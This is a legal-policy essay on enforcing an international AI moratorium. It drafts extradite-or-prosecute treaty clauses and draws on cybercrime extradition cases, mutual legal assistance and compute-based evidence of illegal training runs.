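Pearce's *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, a 2025 article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, proposed that designers of a ban on dangerous AI learn from the International Criminal Court (ICC), the leading example of an international body that enforces obligations against people rather than states. Pearce, a research officer at the Australian National University, pointed out that most proposals borrow from arms control, although private companies and individual researchers do much of the work on AI. Pearce was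 particularly concerned about a company that develops AI illegally in one country and profits from it in another, because no single national regulator can oversee everything the company does.

The article recommends studying three features of the ICC: the principle of complementarity, the duties of states to cooperate with the court, and the political disputes over its legitimacy. Complementarity means that the ICC takes a case only if national authorities are not genuinely willing or able to deal with it. This principle would fill a gap in the Hague formula. If D's prosecutors opened a case against the founder and then deliberately let it collapse, other states would have little recourse under the formula. An international court could examine whether the proceedings were genuine and take over if they were not.

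ICC members must arrest and surrender suspects, but the court has no police and cannot force them to. Mongolia, a member, hosted Vladimir Putin in September 2024 despite the court's warrant for his arrest. An AI court would have the same problem, and a state that had not joined would have no duty to surrender anyone. The court could therefore help when a member was unable or unwilling to hold a trial, but it would do little about a non-member that wanted to attract developers.

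Pearce conceded that giving an international criminal court jurisdiction over dangerous AI development is politically improbable. The United States and China, which matter most for AI, have not joined the International Criminal Court (ICC). Adding a new crime would also require amending the ICC's statute, and the amendment would bind only the members that accepted it. Pearce also noted that the ICC tries only individuals, while companies are likely to be the main targets of AI rules. That obstacle is easier to overcome, since the hybrid court for Lebanon fined a newspaper company for contempt in 2016.

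A hybrid court is the more realistic model for AI. Parties could agree in advance on a statute and a list of judges and technical experts, and a state holding a suspect could ask for a panel to sit in its own courts. This would help a small country that had never handled a case about AI training, and it would not require a permanent institution. But the treaty has to prevent states from using this option to delay. Senegal spent years discussing a special trial with the African Union while no prosecution was under way.

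### Model wording for an AI treaty

The clause below follows the wording of the hijacking and torture conventions where it is suitable, and adds deadlines. "Day 0" is the day a party first has reason to suspect that a person on its territory has committed a covered offence.

1. **Custody.** On Day 0, the party shall detain the person or take other measures to prevent them from leaving. An arrest notice from another party or an alert from the treaty's technical body is sufficient reason to act. The party shall bring a detained person before a judge within 48 hours.
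2. **Notice.** Within 24 hours, the party shall notify the treaty's secretariat and every party that has jurisdiction based on territory or nationality.
3. **Inquiry.** The party shall begin a preliminary inquiry immediately and seek evidence from the states where the work took place. It shall report its findings to the secretariat and the notified parties by Day 30.
4. **Extradition or submission.** If the party does not extradite the person, it shall submit the case to its prosecutors, without exception and whether or not any state requests extradition. It shall do so by Day 90. If another party requests extradition by Day 60, the deadline becomes 30 days after a final refusal or one year after the request, whichever comes first.
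5. **Decision.** The prosecutors shall decide as they would for any ordinary offence of a serious nature, applying the same standard of evidence. Within six months of receiving the case, they shall either bring charges or give the notified parties written reasons for not doing so.
6. **International or hybrid court.** The party may meet its duty under paragraph 4 by surrendering the person to an international or hybrid court whose jurisdiction it has recognised. Negotiations to create such a court do not suspend any deadline.
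7. **Responsibility.** The party owes these duties to all other parties. It may not rely on its domestic law or a lack of money to excuse a breach. Missing a deadline does not end its duties or its courts' jurisdiction.
8. **Disputes.** If negotiation has not settled a dispute about this article within 60 days, any party may bring it before the International Court of Justice.

If D's border officer recognised the founder on 1 March, the main deadlines would be:

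| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notify other parties | 2 March |
| Bring the founder before a judge | 3 March |
| Report the findings of the inquiry | 31 March |
| Last day for an extradition request to extend the deadline for submission | 30 April |
| Submit the case, if no request has arrived | 30 May |
| Submit the case, if A requests extradition on 20 April and D finally refuses on 10 September | 10 October |

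D's deadlines run from the moment it has reason to suspect the founder, because if they ran from arrest, D could avoid them all by never arresting the founder. The alert must be sufficient grounds for a short detention, since a passenger in transit may be gone within hours. The hearing before a judge protects people whom another government has named by mistake or for political reasons. The UN Human Rights Committee considers 48 hours ordinarily sufficient to arrange a hearing.

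The torture convention has no deadline for submitting a case for prosecution. The International Court of Justice read into it a duty to act within a reasonable time, but that standard is hard to apply. When a judge asked Belgium when Senegal had broken the duty to prosecute, Belgium answered that the date could be in 2000 or in March 2001. With a fixed deadline, other parties would know when to complain.

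Speed also matters more for AI than for crimes that are already over. The proceedings between Belgium and Senegal took three years and five months. If the trend Scher and colleagues cite continued, the computation needed for a given capability would fall roughly fortyfold in that time. Any of the founder's colleagues who were still free could then finish the project with far fewer chips.

Ninety days should be enough because D only has to give its prosecutors a file, not prepare for trial. The prosecutors can use the following six months to investigate complex cases, and if they need more time, they can give that as their reason for not yet bringing charges. A deadline for a conviction or even for charges would pressure prosecutors to bring weak cases, and many countries would see it as interference with prosecutors' independence. Requiring written reasons is a milder safeguard that would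 not stop a government from protecting the founder, but would give other parties something specific to challenge.

Extradition proceedings need a separate deadline because appeals can last for years. Under the one-year limit, prosecutors would receive the case even if the courts were still considering the request, and D could still extradite the founder afterwards. Some governments may object to running both procedures at once, but without a limit a state could avoid prosecuting by keeping an extradition case open indefinitely, which is roughly what happened in Senegal after 2005.

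The ban on financial excuses would be fairer if the treaty also created a fund for investigations and trials. Habré's trial had a budget of €8.6 million, which is small compared with the cost of an advanced AI project but a serious expense for a poor country. Contributions could depend on how much AI computing power each party has, so that the states with the largest AI industries paid most.

Negotiators are most likely to drop paragraph 8. The United States and China would probably refuse to let any party take them to the International Court of Justice, as they did under the torture convention. If they would not join otherwise, the drafter should let states opt out of paragraph 8 but not of the deadlines or the duty to give reasons. The other parties could still establish whether a state had missed a deadline, even if they could not sue it.

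## Extradition and the grounds for refusing it

If State D decides to extradite the founder to State A, the founder's lawyers will look for a rule that allows or obliges D to refuse. The closest record of how such cases go comes from computer crime. Hackers, like AI developers, can commit the offence without leaving home, and for more than two decades governments have argued over who should try them.

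### The two cybercrime treaties

Article 24 of the Budapest Convention makes the convention's offences extraditable but leaves the grounds for refusal to the requested state's own law and its other treaties. A state that refuses extradition must put the case before its own prosecutors only if it refused solely because the suspect is its citizen, or because it considers that it has jurisdiction itself. Even then, the requesting state has to ask for the prosecution. The requested state must later report the outcome.

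According to the Council of Europe's commentary, the article creates no duty to prosecute if no state requests extradition, or if a state refuses it on some other ground, such as the suspect's health.

Article 37 of the UN Convention against Cybercrime, in the text published by the Council of the EU, is narrower still. It keeps the extradite-or-prosecute duty for refusals based "solely" on nationality but drops it for refusals based on the state's own claim to jurisdiction. A government that refused on grounds of both nationality and health could argue that the duty did not apply. The article also omits the duty to report the outcome. It adds some useful procedure, however. A state should normally consult the requesting state before refusing and must usually give its reasons afterwards.

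The table compares these rules with the Hague formula, as the International Court of Justice interpreted it in the Habré case. It shows whether a state that does not extradite a suspect must submit the case to its prosecutors.

| Why there is no extradition | Hague formula | Budapest | UN cybercrime |
|---|---|---|---|
| The suspect is a citizen | Yes | If the requesting state asks | If the requesting state asks |
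| The state claims jurisdiction itself | Yes | If the requesting state asks | No |
| Health, human rights, asylum or a political offence | Yes | No | No |
| No state has requested extradition | Yes | No | No |

The Budapest Convention had 82 parties in June 2026 (Council of Europe, *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime*, 2026). The General Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024, and 72 states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025 (Help Net Security, *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime*). By 4 December 2026, it had 96 signatories but only three ratifications (Propp, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, 2026). The United States has not signed it.

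Ratifying the UN Convention against Cybercrime does not guarantee extradition. Vietnam, one of the three states that have ratified it, will treat it as a legal basis for extradition only with parties that do the same, according to the Dutch government's treaty database, *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*.

### Refusing to extradite citizens

Many countries do not extradite their own citizens. Russia's constitution and China's extradition law both forbid it, and China's ban matters a good deal for AI. The 1957 European Convention on Extradition lets any party refuse on this ground.

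What happens next depends on the suspect's home government. The REvil gang locked victims' computer files and demanded payment to release them. In 2021 President Biden urged President Putin to act against such groups, and in January 2022 Russian authorities detained 14 suspected REvil members. Truță (2024), in *Long Sentences for Four Russian Nationals Linked to REvil Ransomware*, quoted a Russian newspaper's account that the case began with a request from abroad. A few weeks after the detentions, Russia invaded Ukraine, and cooperation with the United States stopped.

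Only eight of the 14 came before a court. Prosecutors charged them over stolen payment cards and malicious software, but not for the ransom attacks that had prompted the American complaints. Four were sentenced to between four and a half and six years in October 2024, according to SecurityWeek's *Four REvil Ransomware Group Members Sentenced to Prison in Russia*. The other four were sentenced to five years in June 2025 but were released immediately because the judge counted their time in detention (The Record's *Russia releases REvil members after convictions for payment card fraud* (2025)).

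This had some value, and no treaty required Russia to do it. But a government could satisfy a loosely worded AI clause in the same way, by convicting a developer of tax fraud and ignoring the illegal training run. The clause should require the state to submit the conduct described in the extradition request for prosecution as the covered offence, and to report the result.

The 1957 convention lets a state refuse to extradite a suspect who is its citizen when it decides on extradition, or who becomes one after that decision but before the handover (the text is on the Council of Europe's website). A rich founder could therefore flee and then avoid extradition by buying or being offered a passport. An AI treaty should count only citizenship held at the time of the offence.

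Some states compromise on extraditing their own citizens. The Netherlands, for example, extradites them for trial if they can serve any sentence at home. Under the UN cybercrime convention, this arrangement fulfills the duty to prosecute if both states agree to it. An AI treaty could adopt the same rule, since the arrangement puts the trial where the evidence is.

### Health and human rights

Gary McKinnon, a British man, allegedly broke into dozens of US military and NASA computers from London in 2001 and 2002. He fought extradition in every available court and lost, but in October 2012 the Home Secretary, Theresa May, blocked it. McKinnon had Asperger's syndrome and depression, and May concluded that the risk of suicide was so high that extradition would breach his human rights (BBC News' *Gary McKinnon extradition to US blocked by Theresa May*).

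British prosecutors then declined to try McKinnon. Keir Starmer, then head of the prosecution service, said that most of the witnesses and nearly all the physical evidence were in the United States (The Independent (2012)). Britain had also had no live investigation for many years, because the two countries had agreed in 2002 that he should be tried in the United States (Dark Reading's *Britain Declines To Prosecute Alleged NASA Hacker*). McKinnon was never tried. Britain had joined the Budapest Convention by then, but the convention's extradition article did not require it to prosecute after refusing extradition on health grounds.

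In 2013 Parliament introduced a "forum bar", which lets a British judge block extradition if a substantial part of the suspect's activity took place in Britain. The judge decides by weighing a fixed list of factors, including where the harm occurred, where the witnesses are and the suspect's ties to Britain.

*The Forum Bar* (Min, 2018) identifies Lauri Love's case as the bar's first reported success. American prosecutors accused Love of breaking into the networks of the US Army, NASA, the Federal Reserve and others from his parents' house in 2012 and 2013. A district judge allowed extradition, partly because more than twenty witnesses lived in the United States. Love's case was close to McKinnon's, involving severe depression and a high risk of suicide. In *Love v USA* (2018), the High Court refused extradition both under the forum bar and because it would be oppressive given Love's health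 (Crimeline's *Love v Government Of United States Of America*).

The judges wrote that where the forum bar prevents extradition, "prosecution in this country rather than impunity should then follow", and told prosecutors to proceed with the case against Love (Law Gazette). Two weeks later Love was still waiting to hear whether he would face charges (AOL's *Alleged hacker Lauri Love wants UK probe 'over and done with'* (2018)). A year later prosecutors had not charged him, and he was in court trying to get his computers back.

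It is doubtful whether the Budapest Convention required prosecution. The forum bar resembles a state's claim of jurisdiction, which would trigger the duty to prosecute if the United States requested it. But the health finding was enough on its own to block extradition.

Under the British law, a prosecutor can defeat the forum bar by certifying that there will be no British trial, for example because the evidence is too weak. The suspect can then no longer resist extradition by arguing that the trial should be held in Britain. This rule is worth copying in an AI treaty, which could let a state refuse extradition on forum grounds only if its own prosecutors are ready to take the case.

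States can sometimes resolve health objections through negotiation. In January 2021 a British judge blocked the extradition of Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, because of the risk of suicide in an American prison. The High Court reversed that decision in December, after the United States promised not to hold him under the harshest conditions. A requesting state determined to see an AI developer tried can offer similar promises or agree to a trial elsewhere.

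### Political offences

Treaties have long allowed states to refuse extradition for political offences. The term covers treason and espionage, and often ordinary crimes committed as part of a political struggle. In December 1984 an American judge applied this exception and refused to extradite Joseph Doherty, a member of the Irish Republican Army. Doherty had escaped from custody in Belfast while on trial for killing a British soldier. The United States and Britain then signed a new treaty that removed the exception for most violent crimes, and the United States deported Doherty in 1992.

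The Budapest Convention lets a state refuse extradition for political offences if its own law or treaties allow it. The UN cybercrime convention does too, although the UN's 2003 corruption convention had restricted this exception. The strictest of the four, the 1997 convention on terrorist bombings, forbids parties to treat its offences as political but still lets them refuse a request that is really meant to punish someone for their politics.

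An AI treaty should follow the 1997 model. AI is becoming a political cause, and some people sincerely believe that keeping powerful models from the public gives governments and companies too much power. A researcher who published illegal model weights for that reason could plausibly claim a political motive, but the weights would be just as dangerous. The judge deciding on extradition should consider why the government is requesting it, and can leave the suspect's motive for the court to consider at sentencing.

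### The death penalty

Jens Soering, a German student, admitted killing his girlfriend's parents in Virginia in 1985. British police arrested him the following year. In 1989 the European Court of Human Rights held that Britain could not extradite him if he risked years on death row, given the conditions there, his age and his mental state. Virginia's prosecutors ruled out a death sentence, Britain extradited him in 1990, and a jury convicted him.

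The bar on extraditing suspects who could face the death penalty does little to hinder enforcement, because the requesting state can remove it by promising not to execute the suspect. Most European countries now demand such a promise. Portugal's constitution also requires guarantees when the suspect faces life imprisonment, which would affect requests under a law like the British superintelligence bill.

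An AI offence would probably not carry the death penalty, but a government that regards its models as state secrets might add a charge of espionage, which can be a capital crime in both China and the United States. Most extradition treaties limit this risk through the rule of specialty, under which the requesting state may try the suspect only for the offences covered by the extradition. An AI treaty should include the rule expressly, since some parties may have no other extradition treaty with each other.

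### Asylum

The 1951 Refugee Convention forbids states from returning refugees to a country where their life or freedom would be in danger for reasons such as their political opinions. It excludes anyone if there is serious reason to think they committed a serious non-political crime before they arrived. A state that applies the convention honestly therefore cannot use refugee status to shelter an ordinary murderer.

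Edward Snowden's case shows how a government can use asylum for its own purposes. Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents about its surveillance programmes in 2013 and flew to Moscow. The US Attorney General promised Russia that American prosecutors would not seek the death penalty, but Russia, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, gave Snowden temporary asylum that August. It made him a citizen in 2022, and its constitution bars the extradition of citizens.

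Russia's decision to shelter Edward Snowden did not depend on whether he deserved protection or prison, a question that divides many people. The same would be true of a government deciding whether to shelter an AI developer whose knowledge it wanted.

Asylum protects people only from being sent into danger, not from trial in the country that shelters them. Habré had political asylum in Senegal, and Senegal still had to prosecute him. A state can also extradite a refugee to a country where the refugee would be safe, as long as that country does not send the refugee on to a dangerous one.

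### Arrests during travel

Suspects whose own country will not extradite them are often arrested abroad. Yaroslav Vasinskyi, a Ukrainian, took part in more than 2,500 attacks using REvil's ransomware. Ukraine does not extradite its citizens, but Polish police arrested Vasinskyi when he travelled to Poland in October 2021. Poland extradited him to the United States, where he was sentenced to 13 years and seven months in prison (US Department of Justice's *Sodinokibi/REvil Affiliate Sentenced for Role in $700M Ransomware Scheme*). Four members of the same gang who stayed in Russia were released in 2025 after about three and a half years in detention.

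Roman Seleznev, a Russian who stole credit card numbers, went on holiday to the Maldives in 2014. The Maldives had no extradition treaty with the United States, so the local authorities expelled him and handed him to American agents at the airport. Russia called the handover a kidnapping. Seleznev received a 27-year sentence. An informal handover like this does not fulfil an extradite-or-prosecute obligation.

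The closest parallel to the founder is Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese technology company Huawei. Canadian police arrested her in December 2018 as she changed planes in Vancouver, because the United States wanted to try her for bank fraud. Nine days later China detained two Canadians. The extradition case lasted nearly three years, and Canada never surrendered her. Meng reached an agreement with American prosecutors in September 2021 and flew home, and China released the two men the same day.

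A small state that arrests a well-connected traveller may face consequences. Governments may also undo the arrest later, as when Seleznev went back to Russia in a prisoner exchange in 2024. These cases suggest that arresting suspects while they travel works best when their governments do not care much about them, which would probably not be true of a leading AI researcher.

Suspects also learn to stay in their home countries. In 2013 Russia's foreign ministry warned citizens who might be wanted by the United States not to visit countries that extradite to it.

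States can also use the same procedures to pursue refugees. Hakeem al-Araibi, a Bahraini footballer, had criticised a member of the royal family and obtained refugee status in Australia. In November 2018, while he was on his honeymoon in Thailand, police arrested him on a notice that Bahrain had circulated through Interpol. Interpol withdrew the notice within days because its rules do not allow a state to use notices against refugees who have fled it. Thailand still held al-Araibi for nearly eleven weeks, until Bahrain dropped its extradition request.

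### When states compete for one suspect

In 2017, Greek police arrested Alexander Vinnik, a Russian on holiday who allegedly ran a cryptocurrency exchange for criminals. The United States accused him of laundering billions of dollars. France wanted him over ransom attacks on French victims. Russia also requested his extradition, at first over an alleged fraud worth less than €10,000.

Greek courts approved all three requests for Vinnik's extradition, which left the choice to the justice minister. The minister decided to send him first to France, then to the United States and finally to Russia. France convicted Vinnik of money laundering in 2020. He reached the United States in 2022, pleaded guilty in 2024, and returned to Russia in a prisoner exchange in February 2025.

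The 1957 European convention requires states that receive competing requests for the same person to consider all the circumstances, especially how serious the offences are, where they took place, the order of the requests and the suspect's nationality. Britain faced a similar choice when both the United States and Germany sought Soering, and it preferred the United States because the American request had come first and included evidence.

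Russia's request for Vinnik looks like an attempt to bring a citizen home. A government that wanted to protect an AI founder could do the same by alleging a minor fraud. An AI treaty should therefore give requests for the offences it covers priority over requests for lesser crimes. It could also allow successive trials for different offences, as in Vinnik's case.

### Objections to the UN convention

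Refusals can be obstacles to extradition, but they are also the main protection for people whom a repressive government wants to punish. Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, have opposed the UN cybercrime convention largely because they expect governments to use it against journalists, dissidents and computer security researchers.

Part of the suspicion of the UN cybercrime convention comes from its origins. Russia started the process and asked for offences such as extremism and subversion, though the resulting treaty covers hacking, fraud and similar crimes (Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* (2026)). Propp warns that a UN meeting in January 2027, on whether to negotiate an additional protocol, gives Russia another opportunity. Governments have also failed to agree on how far outside groups may take part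 in the convention's meetings. According to Anjum and Abdalla's *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (2026), some proposals would restrict mention of the situation in particular countries, which would make abuses hard to raise.

Critics also object to the range of crimes for which states must help each other gather evidence. These include any offence that carries at least four years in prison, which in some countries covers criticising the ruler. But Article 37, which governs extradition, applies only to offences defined in the convention itself.

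Defenders of the convention point out that it forbids parties to read it as permitting the suppression of human rights, and that Iran's proposal to delete this rule failed in 2024. The convention does not oblige a state to extradite someone if the state has substantial grounds to believe that the request is meant to punish the person for their race, religion, political opinions or similar reasons. The European Commission, which wants the EU to join, argued in its memorandum *Toelichting bij COM(2025)417* (2025) that the convention is consistent with EU law and values. Australia, Canada and Britain have signed it.

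The reply is only partly convincing, because the persecution rule removes the duty to extradite but does not forbid extradition. A government that is friendly with the persecutor, or wants to avoid trouble, can still hand the suspect over without breaching the convention. Doing so may breach other treaties, such as the torture convention, which bans sending anyone to a country where they would face torture, but not all persecution involves torture.

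Security researchers also object to the convention, because they sometimes probe other people's systems without permission to find and report weaknesses. The convention's offence of illegal access lets countries require dishonest intent but does not oblige them to. A country can therefore prosecute a researcher who meant to help, and request extradition from any other party whose law is equally broad. The convention recognises the value of legitimate security research, but only in its chapter on prevention and only to the extent that national law allows.

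The Budapest negotiators faced the same fear in the 1990s. Betty Shave, who took part for the US Department of Justice, recalled in a Council of Europe volume that many commentators thought the draft would criminalise academic research and the work of security firms. The negotiators believed the intent requirement was enough protection, but they changed the article on hacking tools anyway to emphasise its narrow scope. That seems the right response, because a researcher deciding whether to publish needs to know in advance whether doing so would be a crime. An AI treaty should likewise exempt authorised safety testing in the definition of the offence.

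### Three people an AI clause might catch

Suppose State E, a party to the treaty with no independent courts, says that a scientist who criticised its leader trained an illegal model before moving to State D. Such an accusation is easy to invent, since it needs only a data centre log and a witness. D should be obliged to refuse extradition if the evidence of persecution is strong. Its own prosecutors should still review the file, because critics of a repressive government can also break AI laws, and the persecution rule should not exempt them. If the treaty's inspectors find no sign of the training run, the prosecutors can close the case quickly. If the run did take place, the scientist can have a fair trial in D.

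An extradition request might target a whistleblower. For example, an engineer discovers that a company in State A is secretly training a model above the limit, copies internal records and the partly trained weights as proof, and flies to State D. The company's allies in government might request extradition for theft of trade secrets. That would not be a covered offence, so an AI treaty would create no duty to extradite, although an ordinary extradition treaty between A and D might. The weights are a bigger problem, because the engineer has committed a covered offence if the AI treaty criminalises keeping or transferring an illegal model.

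The draft by Scher and colleagues would give whistleblowers asylum, but asylum does not remove a duty to prosecute. The offence needs a defence for people who take only what is necessary to prove a violation and deliver it promptly to the inspectors or a national authority. The defence should not protect someone who posts model weights on the internet.

A scientist who has lived in State C all their life trains a large model there legally and is then arrested while visiting State D. Unlike McKinnon and Love, who could not have said that hacking was legal where they did it, this scientist can say that the training was legal where it took place.

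D should not extradite the scientist to a party that has no territorial or nationality link to the work, so the question is whether D should try the scientist itself. The treaty could require a formal warning before any such trial, instead of exempting lifelong residents of C from presence-based jurisdiction. The treaty's secretariat would notify the scientist that the work is a crime in all parties, and only work that continued after the warning could lead to a trial. Someone who had lived in a party when it adopted the ban would get no warning.

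### Which refusals to keep

The cybercrime treaties let each state refuse extradition on any ground in its own law. A closed list of grounds would be better for an AI treaty, because otherwise a parliament that wanted to attract developers could create a new ground. Drafters could add the following articles to the model clause in the previous section.

1. **Mandatory refusal.** A party shall not extradite a person if there are substantial grounds to believe that the request is meant to punish the person for political opinions, race, religion, nationality or a similar reason, or that the person would face torture or a flagrantly unfair trial. If the person could face the death penalty, the party shall not extradite without a binding assurance that the requesting state will not impose it.
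2. **Optional refusal.** A party may refuse because the person was its citizen at the time of the offence, or because extradition would be oppressive on health grounds despite any assurances. It may also refuse because a substantial part of the conduct took place on its territory, if its prosecutors confirm that they are ready to take the case.
3. **Political offences.** No party shall treat a covered offence as a political offence.
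4. **Effect of refusal.** Whatever the reason for refusing, the duty to submit the case to prosecutors still applies. The party shall submit the conduct described in the request and report the outcome to the requesting state.
5. **Competing requests.** A request for a covered offence takes priority over a request for a less serious offence.
6. **Refugees.** An arrest notice is not sufficient reason to detain a person whom any party has recognised as a refugee from the state that issued it.

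Articles 1 and 4 depend on each other. A judge who knows that a refused case will go to a prosecutor is freer to take a claim of persecution or illness seriously, whereas under the Budapest rules the judge may be choosing between an unjust extradition and no trial at all. The requesting state also has less reason to complain, because it can still see the case examined even though it loses control of the trial.

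Under Article 6, al-Araibi would not have spent weeks in prison. A party could abuse the article by handing out refugee status to developers, but the exception covers only the notice, so an alert from the treaty's inspectors would still be enough for an arrest.

A duty to submit a case to prosecutors does not guarantee that they will have a viable one, as McKinnon's case shows. When May blocked his extradition, ten years had passed, the police had stopped investigating, and the witnesses were on another continent. The one-year limit in the model clause would help because D's prosecutors could start collecting evidence before extradition was decided.

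## Securing evidence and stopping the work before trial

If State D prosecutes the founder rather than extraditing them, it has the suspect but very little evidence. The founder's phone and laptop may hold useful messages, but the engineers live in State B, the company's accounts are in State A, and the logs and weights are in a data centre in State C. British prosecutors declined to try Gary McKinnon largely because the evidence and the suspect were in different countries. D has to ask the other governments to collect the evidence, and the founder's colleagues may still be training the model while it waits.

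### How mutual legal assistance works

Mutual legal assistance is the formal procedure through which states gather evidence for each other's criminal cases. If D's prosecutor wants the engineers' work records from B, the usual steps are:

1. The prosecutor writes a request explaining the facts, the offence and why the records matter.
2. D's central authority, normally an office in the justice ministry, checks and translates the request and sends it to its counterpart in B.
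3. B's central authority decides whether its law allows it to help. It may refuse if the conduct is not a crime in B.
4. A prosecutor or judge in B orders a search, or orders the company to produce the records. The company may challenge the order.
5. B sends the records back through the same offices, with any certificates that D's courts require.

Some countries add further stages. In Albania, the ministry passes a request to the General Prosecutor, who passes it to a district prosecutor, who must ask a court for permission.

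The Cybercrime Convention Committee's *T-CY assessment report* (2014) examined how well this works for electronic evidence. The committee, which represents the parties to the Budapest Convention, concluded that response times of six to 24 months "appear to be the norm", and investigators often gave up. Most governments kept no statistics, so the figure summarises what they told the committee and is not a proper measurement. It is consistent, though, with a US presidential review group's 2013 report that the United States took about ten months on average to answer foreign requests.

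Much of the delay came from problems such as incomplete requests, poor translations and a shortage of staff who understood the technology. Some of these can be fixed. A protocol to the European convention on mutual assistance, which the UK government (2026) has published, provides for requests to be sent electronically. The *Assessment report on Mutual Legal Assistance* (2017) followed up on the committee's own recommendations.

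Police officers often avoid formal requests by contacting foreign colleagues directly. The committee estimated that police make between 10 and 50 such contacts for every formal request. In many countries, however, prosecutors cannot use information from these contacts in court. Australia accepts only material that arrived through a formal request, while courts in Finland and Hungary can decide how much weight to give information obtained informally. Under an AI treaty, a tip from a foreign police force may therefore be enough to stop a training run but not to convict anyone for it.

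B can save time by opening its own investigation, as the committee recommended. Its police can then collect evidence under their ordinary powers and share it with D. The Budapest Convention also lets a party send information without being asked. Germany reported doing this daily, while France and Japan had little or no experience of it. An AI treaty should make such sharing compulsory, so that when D announces that it is holding the founder, every other party has to send any relevant evidence it already has.

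### Faster tools for electronic evidence

A company can delete its logs long before a formal request arrives. The Budapest Convention therefore allows a party to ask another to have stored data preserved immediately, for at least 60 days, while it prepares the full request. The company keeps the data in the meantime, so preservation does not speed up disclosure.

Each party must also have a contact point available at all hours. The Cybercrime Convention Committee found that some contact points could carry out requests themselves, but that overall they played too small a part in legal assistance. These tools cover electronic evidence of any crime, so parties could already use them for an AI offence, subject to any dual criminality requirement.

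The Second Additional Protocol to the Budapest Convention would let investigators obtain some data without going through the foreign government. Under the text in the British Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2022), an authority in one party can directly order a service provider in another to hand over subscriber information only, such as a customer's name, address and payment details. That could reveal who rented a cluster of chips, but not what they did with it. If the provider refuses or doesn't answer within 30 days (or a longer period set in the order), the investigators have to go through the provider's government.

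A party can also opt out of direct orders, or require notice of each one and tell the provider not to comply. Hungary and Costa Rica require notice in every case, according to the entry *Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch treaty database. A separate article speeds up requests between governments and also covers traffic data, which show who communicated with whom and when. Training logs probably fall outside both categories, so D would still need ordinary legal assistance to get them.

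The protocol also has a faster procedure for emergencies, which it defines as situations with a "significant and imminent risk to the life or safety of any natural person". A government that doubts the dangers of AI could easily deny that a training run meets this test, so an AI treaty should state that any run in progress above the criminal limit counts as an emergency.

The Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention* is not yet in force. It has 52 signatories, including the United States, but only four of the five ratifications it needs. Costa Rica's ratification in April 2026 was the most recent as of September.

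The European Union has moved faster, with a regulation on electronic evidence that took effect on 18 August 2026, according to Cyprus News Agency's *Σε ισχύ ο κανονισμός ΕΕ για ηλεκτρονικά αποδεικτικά στοιχεία σε ποινικές έρευνες* (2026). Authorities in one member state can order a provider in another to produce stored data, including content, within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. For content, the offence must usually carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. An offence with a two-year maximum, such as ignoring a suspension notice under the British bill, would not normally qualify.

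### Proving an illegal training run

The prosecutor has to show how much computation the run used, who was responsible and what they knew. In the four-state example, the evidence would be in several places:

| Evidence | What it could prove | Likely location |
|---|---|---|
| Training logs and saved copies of the partly trained model | When the run took place and how much data it processed | C, perhaps with copies in B |
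| Chip records | Which chips the customer used, for how long and how intensively | C; sales records may be with a supplier elsewhere |
| Weights | The size and design of the finished model | C |
| Staff testimony and messages | Who gave the orders and whether they knew about the limit | A and B |

The weights alone would rarely be enough to prove that a training run was illegal. The computation needed to train a language model is commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text it processes in training). If a seized model has 70 billion parameters, training it on 2.4 trillion tokens would take about 1.01 × 10^24 FLOP, just above the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues, while training it on 2.3 trillion would take about 9.7 × 10^23, which is legal. The weights show the number of parameters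 but not the number of tokens, so the prosecutor would also need the logs or the chip records.

The draft would produce much of this evidence in advance. Developers would have to submit their code, data and an estimate of the computation before any run above 10^22 FLOP. Data centres might have to declare what their chips were doing, and inspectors could rerun some of the work to check those declarations. A secret project would submit nothing, but records of who had held each chip might show that some chips were missing.

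Scher and colleagues would not let inspectors take data or storage devices away from a training facility. This protects companies from theft, but a court will want proof that nobody has altered the evidence. Inspectors could record a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file, and then seal the original. Experts for both sides could examine it on site. The weights need the same treatment because sending a copy to D's prosecutors would spread the illegal model to another country.

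### Secrecy claims

A company will say that its logs and training methods are trade secrets. The 1999 convention on terrorist financing dealt with a similar problem by forbidding parties to refuse legal assistance on the ground of bank secrecy. An AI treaty could forbid refusals based on trade secrecy, and protect the material through closed hearings and limits on who may see it.

Governments will be harder to persuade than companies. Australian law requires the attorney-general to refuse assistance that would prejudice the country's security or national interest, and Albania's justice minister can refuse on similar grounds. The Budapest Convention also permits such refusals. Many governments regard advanced AI as a strategic asset, so they could refuse on these grounds in almost any important case. They are unlikely to give up this exception, but a treaty could require a state that withholds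 the logs to offer a substitute, such as a report by the treaty's inspectors.

Intelligence agencies might also have discovered the run by intercepting messages or breaking into a computer, and they will not want to explain how in court. American law allows a judge to replace classified documents with a summary if the defendant can still make substantially the same defence. That could work for an informant's name, but not for the calculation of how much compute the run used. If the prosecution offers only a certificate that the run exceeded 10^24 FLOP, the defence cannot test the figure, and D's judges should probably reject the certificate. Investigators should therefore use intelligence to find the data centre, then collect evidence there that they can show in court.

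### A week of training and years of procedure

Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen H100 chips would need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. They assume that the chips use 8-bit numbers and run at half their top speed of about 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second each. Sixteen chips would then perform about 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second, so 10^22 operations would take roughly 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days.

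With a hundred times as many chips, the same developer could do a hundred times as much computation in that week. The table extends the estimate to larger clusters and to a run a hundred times over the limit.

| H100 chips | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years |
| 160 | 73 days | 20 years |
| 1,600 | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| 16,000 | 18 hours | 73 days |
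| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |

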